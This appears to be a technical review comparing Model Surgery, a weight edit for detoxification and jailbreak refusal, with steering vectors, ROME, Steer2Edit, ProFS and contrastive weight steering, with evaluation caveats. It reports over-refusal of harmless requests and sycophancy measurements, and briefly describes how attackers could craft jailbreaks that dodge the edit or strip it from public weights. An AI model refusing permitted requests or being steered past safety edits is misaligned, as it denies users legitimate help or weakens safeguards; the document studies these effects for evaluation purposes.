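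Model Surgery was not among the methods they tested, so their study identifies a risk but doesn't show that Model Surgery has the same fault. It may do better, because it adds one fixed direction instead of training the weights toward a particular reply, and its published samples are mostly fluent. But a larger α pushes the model further from its original weights, much as a higher learning rate or more training steps would. Toxicity probably can't keep falling as α rises without the text getting worse.

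A repetition detector would also miss the two odd continuations quoted above, since Dong and colleagues designed theirs to catch only extreme cases. To catch such responses from a model edited with Model Surgery, someone would have to read a sample or use a grader that checks whether the responses make sense.

In the same study, Dong and colleagues found reason for caution about repeated edits. They used DINM to correct ten unsafe responses one after another in each model and counted failures after each correction. Failures fell steadily only in Llama2-7B. Three models became highly repetitive, the edits interfered with one another in Ministral-8B, and Qwen2-7B got worse after more than eight edits. Model Surgery worked for two successive edits, which is too few to rule out a similar decline.

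### What the tests leave out

The jailbreak test doesn't check whether the model still answers harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. The general tests would reveal a model that refused to do mathematics, but not one that refused harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. The toxicity edit needs a similar check with neutral questions about the groups in ToxiGen. In one sample, the edited model responds to hostile statements about people from the Middle East by noting that the Middle East is a region, not a country. Changing the subject is a reasonable response to a hateful prompt, but it would be a fault if the model also did it with sincere questions.

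**Attacks adapted to the edit.** The jailbreak prompts came from an existing benchmark, so nobody wrote them to defeat this edit. The edit responds to one direction in the hidden state, and an attacker could search for wording that makes the same request but moves the hidden state less far along that direction. The 77.4% refusal rate on a fixed list of prompts is therefore an optimistic estimate of how often the model would refuse someone who keeps trying. Attackers might also exploit kinds of toxicity that a single direction represents poorly, which Cho and colleagues found to include threats and identity-based hate.

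**Other languages.** TyDi QA tests whether the model can still answer questions in several languages, but not whether it is less toxic in them. Dong and colleagues translated 100 harmful requests into eight languages and found that edits made in English mostly failed to transfer to other languages. The exception was again Qwen2-7B with DINM, where an English edit cut unsafe responses in Chinese from 86 to 3 out of 100. With FT-M, the same model still gave 41. Since the result depends so much on the model and the method, a developer can't infer from English scores that Model Surgery works in other languages.

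**Newer and more capable models.** All four base models date from 2023. LLaMA2-7B solves only 14.6% of the GSM8K math problems, so damage to its math ability is hard to detect. Feature subtraction cut the reasoning score from 39.0 to 15.7 and the multilingual score from 48.1 to 21.3, yet the math score rose slightly, to 15.5. A low starting score can also make a large loss look small. The edit for more negative replies lowered the GSM8K score from 14.6 to 10.3, a drop of only 4.3 points but 29% of the original score.

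Results from Mistral-7B partly address this concern, since its GSM8K score fell only from 42.8 to 42.5 after the toxicity edit. LLaMA2-70B lost a little more, from 45.8 to 43.8. Recent open models of similar size to LLaMA2-7B solve most GSM8K problems, so damage would be easier to see in them, especially on harder tests. Models that reason at length before answering would be particularly useful to test, because they may write thousands of tokens for one problem, and a small disturbance at each token has many chances to cause a mistake.

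The published scores probably also make the method look a little better than it is. Wang and colleagues compared many variants on the same toxicity benchmarks they use for their main results, and the best score on a test tends to overstate how well a variant will do elsewhere. They also report single scores without error bars. Differences of a few tenths of a point in general ability could easily be noise, though the effects on toxicity are far too large for that.

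No outside group appears to have published a replication of these results. This matters more than usual because, according to the readme, the code may not reproduce them. Repeating the tests on Mistral-7B, and having someone read the responses as well as scoring them, would be inexpensive and would answer several of these questions.

### Checks before trusting an edit

Someone judging Model Surgery or a similar edit should ask for the following:

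- **Count degenerate output as failure.** Report toxic, repetitive and meaningless responses together, and have people read a random sample from the prompts that the edit is meant to affect.
- **Test harmless requests.** Include questions that sound dangerous but aren't, and neutral questions about the groups that appear in the toxicity test.
- **Report several values of α.** Show toxicity, text quality and general ability at each value, so that readers can see whether the chosen setting is stable or lies close to a collapse.
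- **Show the separate scores.** Break toxicity down by category and language, and give each general test its own column, starting with a model that does well on it.
- **Include a random edit of the same size.** Even a random direction lowers toxicity somewhat, so the unedited model is not a sufficient baseline.

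## Choosing between this edit, steering vectors and other weight edits

A steering vector is the closest alternative to Model Surgery, because it also starts from a direction in the space of hidden states. To make one, developers usually average the hidden states of texts that show a behavior, do the same for texts that don't, and subtract one average from the other. While the model runs, extra code multiplies the result, v, by a strength c and adds it to the hidden state h at one or more layers:

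h ← h + cv

Steering adds the same vector, cv, whether the input is an insult or an algebra problem. Model Surgery shifts the selected gate dot products by α(w·x), which grows with the input's component along the probe direction w. This is a good reason to expect fewer side effects from Model Surgery, provided harmless text has little component along w.

### What steering vectors damage

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 ways of making two Gemma 2 chat models work a given concept into their answers. They measured 11 kinds of side effect, including losses in fluency, mathematical ability and resistance to jailbreaks. Any steering method that expressed the concepts more strongly than a prompt written for the purpose also caused more damage overall. Stronger steering generally caused more damage.

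The table shows some of their results for the 9-billion-weight model. A language model graded each quality from 0 to 2, and the figures show how those grades changed from the unsteered model.

| Method | Concept expression gained | Relevance to the question lost | Fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| A-PSR, a trained steering method | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
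| Difference of averages | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Linear probe direction | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

A-PSR adjusts its strength at each token based on the hidden state. It expresses the concepts most strongly, but it still lost an average of 12% of the scale across the eleven measures. So matching the shift to the input, which Model Surgery also does, doesn't prevent side effects by itself. The LoRA row shows that storing the change in the weights doesn't either.

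The last row is the most relevant to Model Surgery, which also uses a probe's weight vector. The probe direction had half the effect of the difference of averages and reduced fluency slightly more. This fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the best direction for detecting a concept is not the best one for steering.

Side effects can also be worse outside the language of the training examples. With the difference of averages, the loss of relevance rose from 0.38 in English to 0.67 across Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, while the gain in concept expression remained.

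These experiments make a model mention something, whereas detoxification makes it avoid something, so the losses from detoxification may differ in size. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested steering for purposes closer to Model Surgery's. One vector was meant to reduce sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. It cut Mistral-7B-Instruct's score on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions graded out of 10, from 8.18 to 1.74. The model's accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions stayed at 55.6%.

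The steering strength came from earlier work, and a weaker setting might have done less harm. But the result shows that a multiple-choice test can miss a near-total loss of writing quality. Model Surgery's unchanged MMLU score is therefore weak evidence that its edit preserves writing quality, and its other general tests don't include open-ended writing either.

### Running cost and undoing the change

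A weight edit adds no computation while the model runs, and a simple steering vector adds very little. In tests by Si and colleagues, LLaMA2-7B-Chat took about 27 milliseconds per token both with and without a refusal vector. Steered answers took 10.8 seconds rather than 8.6 because they were longer. More elaborate methods are slower. ROSE, which compares the model's predictions under two different prompts, took about twice as long per token.

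The practical obstacle to using a steering vector is usually software. A steering vector requires access to the hidden states partway through the computation, but systems that serve models to many users are built to run a standard sequence of steps. Because Model Surgery edits the weights, it produces an ordinary model file that any compatible system can load.

This difference is smaller than it looks, because the edit has a simple form. Let G be the gate projection of one layer, with 11,008 rows and 4,096 columns. Let m be a list of 11,008 numbers, with 1 for each selected row and 0 for every other row. The edit to the layer is then

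G ← G + α·m·wᵀ

Every selected row of the matrix m·wᵀ equals w, and every other row is zero. The matrix is rank-one because all its rows are multiples of a single vector. Multiplying the added term αm·wᵀ by an input x gives α(w·x)m, which adds the same amount, α(w·x), to the output of each selected row. The direction w is the same in every layer, but m differs.

LoRA also adds a product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix, so a rank-one LoRA adapter can represent this edit exactly. A developer could leave the original weights alone and load the edit as an adapter, which would allow a different α for each user but would add one dot product per layer. A steering vector that applies to every token is a constant added to a layer's output, so a developer could store it as a bias term. LLaMA2's layers have no bias terms, so this would need a small change to the architecture.

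A developer who writes the edit into the weights can undo it, apart from rounding error, by subtracting αw from the selected rows. Keeping a copy of the original rows makes the reversal exact and takes about 134 megabytes at 16 bits per weight. Anyone else with the weights can also remove the edit or add the opposite one, so it can't protect a model whose weights are public.

### ROME and editing a single fact

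ROME, the best-known method for editing facts, also makes a rank-one change, in this case to the down projection of one layer. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022).

Suppose a developer wants a model to place the Eiffel Tower in London. Let k be the list of neuron activations when the model processes the words "Eiffel Tower", and let t be an output that would lead it to write "London". ROME finds t by a small optimization. If D is the down projection, the edit has the form

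D ← D + (t − D·k)·cᵀ, where c·k = 1

Multiplying the new matrix by k gives D·k + (t − D·k) = t, so the chosen input now produces exactly the chosen output. For another input k′, the output changes by (t − D·k)(c·k′), so the edit has little effect on other subjects if c has a small dot product with their activations. ROME uses statistics from ordinary text to choose a c that keeps these dot products small.

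In Model Surgery, w corresponds to c because it determines which inputs trigger the change, but nothing corresponds to the target t. The list m only marks which gates will move, and the change then passes through SiLU, the up projection's values and the down projection before it reaches the hidden state. Doubling α doesn't double the final effect, and no simple formula gives the α needed for a desired output, so a developer has to find it by testing.

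Model Surgery's looser edit suits a broad behavior better than ROME's precise one. A fact has an identifiable subject and a right answer, and a good edit should affect little else. Toxicity has no single triggering phrase or correct reply. An edit for it has to work on insults that weren't in the training data, so it needs a direction that many inputs share.

*Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) adapted AlphaEdit, a fact editor, to change a broad behavior, refusal. AlphaEdit solves for chosen outputs while restricting the edit so that it barely affects a set of harmless inputs. Here the chosen outputs were the MLP outputs found in refusals. LLaMA2-7B-Chat's refusal rate on jailbreak prompts only moved from 49.9% to 50.3%. Sun and colleagues give two reasons, which the experiment doesn't separate: the restriction is too tight for a broad behavior, and AlphaEdit changes the MLP of only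 one layer, while safety behavior is spread over many layers and over attention as well.

### Steer2Edit fixes the output direction

Sun and colleagues' method, Steer2Edit, turns a steering vector into many small weight edits. It changes only weights that write directly to the hidden state, namely the output matrix of each attention head (one of the parallel units that make up attention) and the down-projection column of each MLP neuron. Steer2Edit therefore specifies the direction in which each edited part will change the hidden state, which Model Surgery leaves unspecified.

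For each layer, Sun and colleagues compute one steering vector from the attention outputs and another from the MLP outputs. For refusals, each vector is the average output during refusals of harmful requests minus the average during helpful answers to harmless ones. Let v be this vector, rescaled to length 1, and let W be the matrix of one head or neuron. The edit is

W ← W + λ·v·kᵀ, where k = Wᵀv / (length of Wᵀv)

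Every change in the output lies along v. The vector k makes the change largest on inputs for which the component already writes strongly along v, in either direction. The number λ sets the strength and sign of the edit. It depends on g, the cosine between v and the component's output for its average input μ:

g = cos(v, W·μ)

λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − ρs, 0) / (ρ(1 − s))

ρ limits the overall size of the edits, and s determines how many components stay unedited. With ρ = 0.2 and s = 0.8, the cutoff ρs is 0.16. A head with g = 0.30 gets λ = 3.5, one with g = 0.20 gets λ = 1, and one with g = 0.10 gets no edit. A negative g gives a negative λ, which weakens a component that works against the desired behavior.

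With this formula, the edit adds λ(k·μ)v to the output for the average input. Both λ and k·μ have the same sign as v·(W·μ), so their product is positive and the edit pushes the output toward v. On a particular input, the push can still point the other way. Model Surgery doesn't guarantee the direction of the push for either the average input or a particular one, because it doesn't check what the selected neurons write.

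Steer2Edit beat the strongest of three steering baselines by 17.2% on safety at matched performance on general tasks. Safety was measured by how often LLaMA2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct refused harmful requests with attack text added. Some results for LLaMA2-7B-Chat show the tradeoff between safety and general accuracy, which is the average accuracy on school mathematics, programming and commonsense questions.

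| Method | Harmful requests refused | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 49.9% | 35.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 50.3% | 35.0% |
| AUSteer | 77.2% | 30.2% |
| Steer2Edit | 88.2% | 28.0% |

The edit lowers the model's general accuracy by about a fifth, which the comparison at matched performance doesn't show. The loss was larger in LLaMA2-70B-Chat, where accuracy on school mathematics fell from 48.3% to 26.9%. But in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer model that also accepts images, refusals rose from 73.9% to 98.2% while general accuracy only fell from 76.6% to 76.0%.

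AUSteer, which strengthens selected activations while the model runs, comes fairly close to Steer2Edit's results. Some of Steer2Edit's advantage over ordinary steering may therefore come from choosing components carefully rather than from editing weights. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't separate these two effects. The choice of components also mattered in their other experiments. When they spread the edits over all components, LLaMA2-7B-Chat refused almost nothing and its general accuracy fell to 6.3%.

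Steer2Edit also tested whether the edited model refused harmless requests that sound dangerous, which Model Surgery did not test. The unedited LLaMA2-7B-Chat refused 60.1% of these requests, and Steer2Edit raised this to 66.4%. Ordinary steering refused nearly as many of them, 65.8%, but refused only 60.5% of the harmful requests.

For refusals, Steer2Edit made most of its changes in a few attention heads in later layers and almost none in MLP neurons. In Model Surgery, by contrast, editing gate rows worked best, and editing the attention output matrix didn't reduce toxicity at all. Both findings could be right, because the experiments concern different behaviors and Steer2Edit never edits gate rows. The attention output matrix also takes the heads' results as input instead of the hidden state, so w has no natural meaning on its input side. The poor result there doesn't rule out an edit that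 uses a direction on the output side.

### Removing a subspace or subtracting two fine-tunes

ProFS removes toxic directions from the weights instead of adding anything. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, start with matched pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences. At each layer they edit, they subtract the hidden states of one from those of the other and remove the component along the average non-toxic state, which mostly reflects common words. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors, then gives a few toxic directions. If P is the matrix that projects onto them, the edit to the down projection is

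D ← (I − P)·D

where I leaves a vector unchanged. Afterward, the MLP can't write anything along the removed directions, whatever the input. Attention still can, and so can any layer that the developer leaves unedited, so this doesn't guarantee harmless text.

ProFS requires choosing carefully how many directions to remove, because removing too many would damage harmless writing. In GPT-2, the words closest to the first two directions were mostly swear words, but those closest to the third and fourth concerned disclaimers, nations and other ordinary topics. But ProFS can represent toxicity with more than one direction, and Uppaal and colleagues report that it needs far less data than DPO and is more robust to wrong labels, which would be useful with noisy labels like Jigsaw's.

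Si and colleagues describe ProFS and note that edits of this kind add no running time, but they did not test weight editing. Their results on steering and prompting are therefore not evidence for or against ProFS. No method they tested improved safety, truthfulness and bias together, even in combination with others. A developer who edits a model for one of these should also measure the other two.

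Contrastive weight steering takes its direction from training. It extends the task vector, which comes from a single fine-tune. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, uses two small fine-tunes, one toward a behavior and one toward its opposite. Subtracting their weight changes gives

(θ₊ − θ₀) − (θ₋ − θ₀) = θ₊ − θ₋

where θ₀ is the original set of weights and θ₊ and θ₋ are the two fine-tuned sets. Changes that both runs share, such as adapting to the format of the examples, should largely cancel. An ordinary task vector keeps them.

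In tests on sycophancy and deliberately induced misalignment, the method often carried over to unfamiliar situations better than steering hidden states, before general ability suffered. It also reduced sycophancy that had developed during fine-tuning for another task, while keeping the gains on that task. But it needs two training runs, so it lacks Model Surgery's main practical advantage.

### Which method suits which need

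The methods differ in what their formulas settle before anyone tests the model.

| Method | What it changes | What it needs | What the formula fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | Hidden states | Contrasting texts | The same shift for every input |
| Model Surgery | Gate rows | Labeled texts and a probe | Which inputs move the gates |
| ROME | One down projection | A fact and a target output | The output for one input |
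| Steer2Edit | Attention output matrices and down projections | Contrasting responses | The direction of each push |
| ProFS | Down projections | Toxic and non-toxic pairs | Directions the edited MLPs can't write |
| Contrastive weight steering | Model weights | Two small fine-tunes | The balance between two trained changes |

None of the three 2026 evaluations described above includes Model Surgery, and Wang and colleagues did not compare it with ROME or ProFS. Their nearest test of a steering vector was feature subtraction, which acts only on the last hidden state and lowered general ability by 14 points. That test is a poor substitute for testing a vector tuned at a middle layer.

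Steer2Edit raised LLaMA2-7B-Chat's refusal rate more than Model Surgery did and reduced its general ability more, but the two papers used different attacks and different tests of general ability, so their scores aren't directly comparable. A stronger Model Surgery edit might give a similar trade-off, or it might break the model.

For a chat model, a developer should try a prompt first. Prompting takes little effort, and it worked better than steering in Yang, Jiang and colleagues' tests. But a prompt can make a model too cautious. In Si and colleagues' tests, LLaMA2's chat model refused 91% of a set of harmless requests when given its standard safety prompt, up from 40%. If prompting fails, a steering vector is convenient for experiments because a developer can change its strength from one request to the next.

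Model Surgery is a reasonable choice for detoxifying a small base model when the developer has labeled text but lacks the resources to train the model. Prompting may not work because base models often follow instructions poorly. If the data contains matched pairs of toxic and harmless sentences, ProFS is also worth trying, especially when there are few pairs or the labels are unreliable.

Steer2Edit has stronger evidence for making a chat model refuse more jailbreaks, but developers who use it need to check how much general ability their model loses. Contrastive weight steering suits developers who can run two small fine-tunes and need the change to hold in situations unlike their examples. ROME is the right kind of tool only when the problem is a specific fact.
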